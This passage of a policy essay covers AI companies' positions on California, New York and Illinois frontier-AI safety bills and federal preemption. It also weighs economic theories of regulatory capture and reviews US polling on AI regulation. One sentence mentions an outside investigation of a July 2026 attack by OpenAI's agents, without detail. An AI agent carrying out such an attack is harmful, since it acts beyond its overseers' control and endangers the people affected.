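This episode fits neither side of the argument well. A company that wanted strict tests in order to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask the state to give up its main power to enforce them. But Anthropic, the developer most associated with calls for safety rules, had just helped weaken the strictest bill on offer. Its August letter did predict that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and Amodei published his plan for them 22 months later.

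The amended bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that he wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis.

Opponents had said the bill would help the biggest companies. The Chamber of Progress told the Assembly committee that it would "entrench the largest incumbent players". But Gizmodo lists Amazon, Google and Meta among the members of the trade groups, including the Chamber, that later fought the bill's successor. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta to the original bill is good evidence that they did not expect to profit from it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, argued that this opposition proved the capture theory exactly wrong, but that goes too far, because a company can fight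 a strict state law and still hope for a friendlier federal one.

### SB 53, the version that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The transparency law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for what the framework must achieve. Developers must also report serious incidents and may not retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

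Legislators narrowed even this bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, but would send the state a confidential summary. A sponsor told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the last amendments.

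Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days before the final votes, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. The law resembles what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. Companies write their own plans, the state punishes dishonesty about them, and most incidents must be reported within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had proposed in place of 72 hours. The researchers' report had also recommended transparency, so the resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's letter shaped the law. The law omits the more demanding part of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made a company liable if its weak plan contributed to a disaster.

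Despite the concessions, two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), urged Newsom to veto SB 53, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, complained that a law on how developers build models might squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Meta then called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, though neither had championed the bill.

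An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework seemed to require. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the text was ambiguous. *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going* (2026), an unsigned and hostile blog post from Control Plane Labs, concludes that companies set aside their own standards whenever these conflict with a release schedule. One disputed case cannot establish that, but it shows why legislators elsewhere wanted someone outside the company to check.

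### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from two Democratic legislators, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have required developers to publish a plan and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against an unreasonable risk of disaster, and let the attorney general seek between $10 million and $30 million from those that did not comply, according to Salib (2025) in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*.

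Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups opposed New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic took no formal position at first, though its co-founder Jack Clark publicly worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the changes. The rewritten act closely follows California's law and lowers the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

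The act also seems to have lost its audits when it was rewritten. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that negotiators quietly dropped an audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. Capitol News Illinois reports that a single audit remained, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds nothing in New York's law comparable to the annual audits that Illinois later required.

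In Illinois, the two leading developers began on opposite sides. In April 2026 OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, even those involving biological or nuclear weapons, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill required developers to publish a safety plan but had no means of enforcing this. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill on safety plans, incident reports and harm to children. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the near-total protection in SB 3444 "pretty indefensible".

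Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored it, and the Secure AI Project helped shape it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Five senators and no House members voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law copies the main provisions of the California and New York laws and adds an annual independent third-party audit, starting in 2028.

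TechNet objected that the state was asking private auditors for subjective judgments before national standards existed, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The trade groups CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed the bill on similar grounds. But the audit only establishes whether a company has followed its own framework, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project acknowledged that a company could pass while releasing a dangerous model.

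OpenAI's support is weaker evidence that it wants regulation than it first appears. The company already published a framework, and by 2026 California required it to. One of its officials told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could set a "de facto national direction", so a third law on the same model also made it less likely that states would adopt different rules. Still, OpenAI accepted an annual audit that most of the industry's lobbyists were trying to block, without getting a federal law in return.

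### Overriding the states

The companies divided most sharply over whether the federal government should block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. OpenAI had already asked the White House, in March, to relieve developers of state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

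Supporters of preemption argue, reasonably, that fifty different laws would be costly to follow and that a single state should not decide how much risk the country takes. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, answered that no state had a law on catastrophic risk in June 2025, so there was no patchwork to remove. He predicted that states that wanted one would probably copy a good example, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states doing so. He also pointed out that Congress's proposed ban would put nothing in place of the laws it blocked. A company that asks for one national standard may sincerely want regulation, but supporting that particular bill meant supporting the absence of any frontier safety law, state or federal.

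A second attempt to override state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, failed late in 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, since a president cannot cancel them himself. In its federal blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI still asks Congress to override the states, but proposes federal requirements in exchange.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) |
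|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld support, then leaned in favour | Supported | Voiced concerns, then welcomed the rewritten act | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Hinted at opposition, then welcomed the law | Welcomed the rewritten act | Supported | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Lobbied for it |
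| Meta | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed; it praised the signed law | Its trade groups opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Not among the named opponents | Supported |

A company and a trade group it helps fund can take different positions on a bill. Meta praised SB 53, for example, while one of its trade groups asked the governor to veto it. A trade group's position is also a compromise among its members, so it is less certain evidence of what Google or Meta wanted than a letter from the company itself.

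### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that Meta spent more than $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic had spent $720,000 in 2024. These totals are hard to interpret because they cover every issue a company raised in Washington, exclude lobbying in the state capitals where the four bills were decided, and do not separate spending for regulation from spending against it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* cites a count in which the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

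Campaign spending is easier to interpret, because the committees state their goals. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which means it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants a light national standard in place of state laws, and it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. By the end of the year it said it had raised $125 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into committees it had set up for state elections.

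That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that two former members of Congress, one from each party, had founded to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Critics of the safety movement can fairly cite this gift as evidence that an AI company pays for part of the campaign for regulation. But Leading the Future alone had raised about six times as much to oppose state rules. By early 2026, far more of the industry's declared election money was going towards opposing such rules than supporting them.

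### Influence that filings do not record

Companies also shape policy in ways that disclosure forms don't cover. Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences the United States government for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting, or getting officials to concentrate on some problems and neglect others. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, often through funding, and nine mentioned companies' control of the information that officials rely on. Seven described officials deferring to the industry because of its prestige, and seven described influence over the press.

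These experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The first two outcomes are nearly the opposite of the suspicion that companies are pressing for burdensome safety tests. The third is closer to that suspicion, because a law confined to catastrophic risks might crowd out rules on privacy or discrimination.

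Interviews like these record what informed people believe, but they cannot show that a meeting or a grant changed a law. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, which is weak evidence of how often companies use it or how well it works. The researchers interviewed only 17 people, chosen for their expertise, so the difference between ten mentions and nine is not meaningful. The study also predates the super PACs.

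*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that safety techniques themselves can help companies avoid binding rules. In their account, companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough for governments to rely on voluntary promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain score, but also as too new a science to write binding rules about. More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which helps justify delaying legislation. Yew and Judge find a similar pattern with open-source models, for which Google sought an exemption from the European AI Act and largely got one.

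Yew and Judge cite as evidence Amodei's August 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of safety science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The quotation is accurate, but Amodei also told the governor in that letter that the bill would probably do more good than harm. A company using immature science purely to delay would not have written that. Yew and Judge's argument is about what the techniques allow companies to do. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their argument is consistent with what happened in California, where legislators removed audits from SB 53 but left companies to describe their own tests.

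### Ties between safety groups and the industry

Calls for regulation from outside the industry are less independent than they seem if the groups that sponsor safety bills and the evaluators who test models depend on AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the evaluators too close to the leading laboratories. One of the lead outside investigators of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to researchers who develop evaluations.

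A sponsor of SB 1047 faced a similar complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing and might have gained customers from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics of the bill drew attention to it.

METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former laboratory employees are well qualified to test the laboratory's models. The point about expertise is fair, since aviation and banking supervisors also recruit from the businesses they oversee. But the need for expertise only explains the conflict of interest and doesn't remove it. METR has also accepted free model access and computing credits from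 the companies it evaluates.

OpenAI has suspected that Musk was funding Encode. In 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, the company subpoenaed the group in its lawsuit with Musk to find out. Encode said that he was not funding it. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's lawyer, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of the bill, which OpenAI denied.

The bills are a better test of independence than the friendships and marriages. The sponsors of SB 1047 promoted a state office, audits, and penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and Anthropic spent the summer trying to remove much of what the sponsors had written. An industry front would not have promoted such a bill. Evaluators are more exposed to industry pressure than campaigners, because a developer can reward or punish them directly. Yew and Judge compare them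 to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had reason to rate them generously. Under Illinois's law, each developer will hire its own auditor.

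## Economic theory of why firms ask to be regulated

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more or keeps new ones out of the market. Economists worked this out long before anyone proposed testing AI models. Their theories give good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for regulation, but each applies only under certain conditions, which AI testing laws don't always meet.

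### Stigler on who obtains regulation

The classic account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something an industry can acquire by giving political parties votes and resources such as campaign money. Companies can't compel people as governments can, so an industry may want to use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices.

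Stigler argued that a powerful industry has reason to prefer a limit on entry or output to a cash subsidy, because the limit keeps the gain among existing firms. His example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but it would have attracted new refiners, who would take a share of it. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

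Voters put up with this because the cost to each is small. Learning about an oil quota and campaigning against it would take a consumer more time and money than ending it would save. Each firm gains a great deal, so the firms organise. A legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect them all to back a more agreeable successor.

Stigler's most quoted claim is that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An essay in ProMarket calls this an overclaim and lists it first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler allowed that government may thrust regulation on an industry, though he thought burdensome rules were the exception. His evidence was also mixed. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found stricter limits where trucks competed most with railways,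 as his theory predicts. But states with better roads allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, which is what a public worried about road damage would want.

A licence is the AI policy request that best fits Stigler's theory, because it directly controls who can enter the market. AEI says economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for one in 2023, and quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". It adds that a licence leaves companies fewer ways to compete, because having to meet the same requirements makes their products more alike. The article accepts that Altman's worries about safety are genuine. By this reasoning, OpenAI's June 2026 plan, under which nobody could block a release, is less useful for keeping out competitors than the licence Altman requested in 2023.

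### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory deals mainly with what an industry wants, and much less with the campaigners who often want the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle began to rethink how regulation works after joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed rules. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew plenty, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

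Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why firms seek regulation through the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, so politicians can help the bootleggers without appearing to. The two groups need not meet or like each other. Regulators also like such laws because a simple rule that treats everyone alike is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong.

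The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It considers many of the campaigners sincere, but thinks the outcome is the same as if the companies had lobbied alone. It suggests that competition motivates the developers. Leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A company under that pressure might well want the state to slow its rivals down. R Street also mentions a more defensive motive, that a company expecting harsh regulation may ask for a milder version while it can still influence the text.

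This theory plausibly explains why the two groups might end up on the same side. It doesn't show that they did, and several of the largest developers opposed the bills that safety groups sponsored. It also doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right about the danger, since drinking can do serious harm regardless of how much bootleggers earn on Sundays. Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

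R Street's remedy is private governance, in which competing organisations set standards and lose business if their assurances prove unreliable. Its models are insurers and credit-rating agencies. The rating agencies are an awkward example, since Yew and Judge cite them as a warning about AI evaluators.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model this mechanism in a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. If a new product standard makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they cut their output and the market price rises. The dominant firm then sells at the higher price, though it may also have to pay to meet the standard. It gains when the standard raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

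With the dominant firm's output held constant, their result for the price can be written as:

price rise = m ÷ (1 + e ÷ (s × f))

Here m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, and s is their share of the market. How strongly customers' purchases respond to price is measured by e, and how strongly the small firms' output responds is measured by f. Suppose the rule adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost, and s is 0.5, e is 1 and f is 2. The price then rises by 50 cents, and the dominant firm gains if complying costs it less than 50 cents a unit. If customers respond four times as strongly to price, so that e is 4, the price rises by only 20 cents.

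For a would-be monopolist, raising rivals' costs has advantages over selling below cost to drive them out. The firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit even if its rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman add that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

But testing an AI model before release is largely a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. It doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so m is zero and the formula gives no price rise. Some other safety rules would raise marginal cost, such as a requirement to screen every request for misuse. With testing, the dominant firm can gain only if the expense drives some rivals out or discourages new ones from starting. Critics who say that testing would entrench the leading companies are therefore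 making a claim about entry and exit, and whether it holds depends on how large the fixed cost is for a small firm.

### An illustrative compliance cost

Suppose that complying with a testing law costs every company $10 million a year. The figure is invented, since nobody can estimate the real cost until the tests are chosen. The table shows the burden on three imaginary companies, with and without an exemption for those earning less than $500 million.

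| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the smallest company pays a fifth of its revenue, 400 times the share the largest pays. Few companies could survive that, so the law would protect the $20 billion company very effectively. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and has a slight cost advantage over the other two. If the large company raised its prices, exempt competitors could take its customers.

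The burden then falls most heavily on a company that has just grown large enough to be covered. If a company has $490 million in revenue, its next $10 million in sales will bring $10 million in compliance costs. It might stay below the threshold or sell itself to a bigger competitor. This matters for competition because a company of that size is a more serious threat to the leaders than one with $50 million in revenue. Still, most companies could absorb a cost of 2% of revenue. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a developer can afford. For a startup with few sales but enough investment to pay for a $100 million training run, the cost threshold in California's vetoed bill, compliance would add a tenth to that expense.

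The exemption in the table resembles real ones. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that New York's transparency law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's, and that Amodei cites both laws as examples of sparing small companies. A company hoping to burden startups would be unlikely to ask for such an exemption. Stigler's theory still allows for it, because he thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%.

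Frazier reports that startups say revenue exemptions do not fully free them from compliance costs, and concludes that lawmakers should consider companies' experience as well as the text of a bill. For example, a large customer might require its suppliers to meet the same standard as a covered developer, or investors might want proof that a startup could comply once it grew. A developer might also pass its new costs on to startups that build products on its model. These costs would probably be smaller than the full $10 million, but only data from exempt companies could show how much smaller.

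### The Carpenter and Moss test for capture

A theory of how companies could gain from a rule doesn't establish that they shaped it for that purpose. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney thought the commission regulating the railways satisfied public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would adopt the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They also object to inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits, as two economists did when they found that EPA and OSHA rules burdened small firms more and called this predation.

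Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a stricter definition of regulatory capture, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. A critic has to state what the public interest is and show that policy has repeatedly moved away from it and towards what the industry wants. The critic also has to show that the industry acted with the intention of causing that shift, so a rule that happens to suit a company would not qualify.

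The public interest is the hardest of these to establish for AI testing. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the law as a benchmark and checking whether officials have departed from what legislators intended. That works when an agency already has a statute to enforce, but much of the argument over AI is about what the statute should say. Someone who thinks the public interest lies in preventing catastrophes will judge OpenAI's blueprint differently from someone who gives equal weight to privacy, discrimination or cheap new products.

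A shift in policy is easier to show, because legislatures keep successive drafts. Legislators amended both of California's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, towards what companies had asked for. The drafts can't show whether the amendments also moved the bills away from the public interest, because that depends on whether the provisions they removed, such as SB 53's independent audits, would have worked.

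Letters and lobbying disclosures also record the companies' actions. In its letter of July 2024, for example, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and gave public reasons for them. An investigator would need internal documents to find out whether the company believed those reasons, and the documents might show that it had several motives at once.

On this evidence, the best-documented possible cases of capture are those in which companies weakened a law. The testing plans that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 cannot yet meet the definition, because there is no policy they could have diverted, but they contain features that would make capture easier later. For example, OpenAI's plan would have the government's testing office develop its methods with the companies it tests.

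News coverage also suggests that industry mostly pushes for weaker rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. The study defines capture broadly, including breaking or stretching existing copyright and privacy law, so many of its instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. It counts instances in news reports and doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs.

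In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that the old view, in which powerful firms obtain barriers to entry from a friendly regulator, has become harder to reconcile with the facts as health, safety and environmental rules have spread. One reason they give is that fewer regulators now deal with a single industry. That is less reassuring for AI, because many of the proposals would create a regulator for AI alone.

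In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) uses data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups are more likely to call the process captured when they fail to get what they want. This might help explain how free-market critics and critics of the technology industry can both see capture in AI policy but disagree about what a policy without it would contain.

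Some safety campaigners share the worry. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments favour small, well-organised groups and will therefore redirect even a successful safety campaign. His example is the environmental movement, which won a law requiring reviews of federal projects. That law, he says, now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a campaigner formerly of OpenAI, replied that regulation often goes wrong but that doing nothing would be worse. He agreed that rules built on testing models and then fixing the problems were at high risk of capture, because they might end up restraining everyone except the largest companies. He preferred, as a minimum, to require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Hiding a model's abilities would then be illegal, and no official would have to decide which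 models are acceptable.

### A model in which weak rules backfire

The theories so far are about competitors, but companies that work together can also have reasons to want a rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further or walk away. If the specialist walks away, neither company earns anything.

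In the simplest version, customers pay in proportion to the safety of the final product. Each company pays for its own improvements, and doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. The table applies the paper's formulas to its simplest case, with every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety | Safety of the generalist's model | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
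|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the middle row, the rule backfires. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The final product is slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. Such a rule backfires only when its minimum is lower than the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway.

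The theorem is about rules that cover only the companies adapting a model, so it doesn't show that any weak safety law makes AI more dangerous, as the paper's title could suggest. A frontier testing regime covers the generalist, the company that builds the model. A reader of this paper should worry more about requests for government to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone, as IBM urged at the 2023 Senate hearing.

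In the bottom row, both companies face a demanding minimum, and both earn more than they would without it. They could have agreed on the same levels privately, but the specialist would have made more money by breaking the agreement once the generalist had done its share. A law prevents this, so each company can invest more without that risk. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some real companies ask for regulation.

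These results depend on strong assumptions. Customers have to notice safety and pay for it, which is doubtful when the harm would fall on somebody else, and the regulator has to measure safety accurately and punish every violation. A second version of the model adds performance and produced both effects again in nearly 50,000 simulated games, but it still assumes that customers pay for safety. The model has only one generalist, so it can't show whether a rule would help a leading developer against its rivals.

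### When private gain and public benefit coincide

The bottom row of that table shows one way a rule can benefit both companies and safety, but there are others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, came to a less absolute view of it. The FDA requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which is expensive, and large established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman treats this as a drawback that even a rule that improves health may have. A pharmaceutical company might support drug testing because it keeps out small competitors, and patients might still be better off with the tests.

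Salop and Scheffman (1986) found in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that a rule that raises rivals' costs has an uncertain effect on the public. It usually raises prices, which hurts customers, but it can also shift production from less efficient firms to more efficient ones. An assessment of an AI testing law would also have to count any accidents the law prevented.

Amodei's argument for slowing AI development resembles the case in the bottom row, since he says each developer would prefer a slower pace if the others could not race ahead. But the companies in the model make different parts of one product, and their customers get a better product when the companies hold each other to an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing products, and an agreement between them to slow down would make customers wait longer for better models. The public would gain only if the extra time made AI safer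 by enough to justify the wait.

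## What surveys show the public wants

Economic theory can explain why a company might ask for a testing law, but it can't establish whether anyone else wants one. The critics' second premise, that the public is not asking for such a law, could mean that people don't want testing, that they want it but don't organise for it, or that they had no part in putting it on the political agenda. Polls can establish what people prefer once an interviewer has raised the subject. They are weaker evidence about organising, since answering a question takes less effort than joining a campaign, and they can't show why a legislator wrote a bill. A large majority in a poll does not refute the premise on its own, because "asking" for a law ordinarily means campaigning or voting for it.

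### Support for rules and a slower pace

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that chose their respondents at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Concern already led by about two to one when Pew first asked in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. This timing counts against David Sacks's claim that wealthy donors manufactured the public's distrust, though donors could have added to it since.

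The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half gave innovation the same importance (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

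In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The result is less specific than it looks because "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, data security is a separate and less disputed matter, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

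Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has a question closer to the proposals in Congress. Some 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Opinion looks similar in Britain, where 89% want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers and only 15% think there is enough regulation now.

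Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but this reads a little too much into the answers, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. In an October poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% rated human extinction from AI as a high risk. Even that lower figure counts against Matthew Adelstein's suggestion that ordinary people don't worry about catastrophe.

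### Testing before release, and who should do it

In the Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. But asking who should test assumes that somebody should, so the answers can't show how many people want a law to require testing.

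The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for more caution in developing AI, conducted its *Poll* while the European Union was still debating its AI Act. In it, 64% of respondents said the United States needed similar regulation to impose testing requirements on powerful models. The same share wanted the government to be able to shut down the riskiest AI research if necessary, and 16% did not.

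In June 2024 the institute asked voters how America should use its lead in AI. Time reports that half wanted America to stop any country from building a powerful system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Neither of the institute's questions about testing measures support for testing alone, because the earlier one also mentioned putting safety before speed and the later one also mentioned preventing an arms race.

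The preference for independent experts still matters for designing a regime, because many of Gallup's respondents might not accept an auditor whom the developer hires and pays, as Illinois's law allows. Opinion was more evenly divided on who should write the rules: 54% said the government, 53% said companies working together, and only 16% said each company for itself.

### How the questions can mislead

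Survey questions that present a policy alone inflate support for it, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes (agreement bias). The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter on pausing AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. The wording and dates differ, but the milder alternative probably explains much of the gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

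Answer choices also matter when the question is only about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey that let people say they were not sure. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* describes a question that first gave an argument for each side, citing better lives and richer economies for speeding up and risks to safety for slowing down. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a Harris poll that allowed only two answers. AI Impacts collected early polls, including one by the firm Public First.

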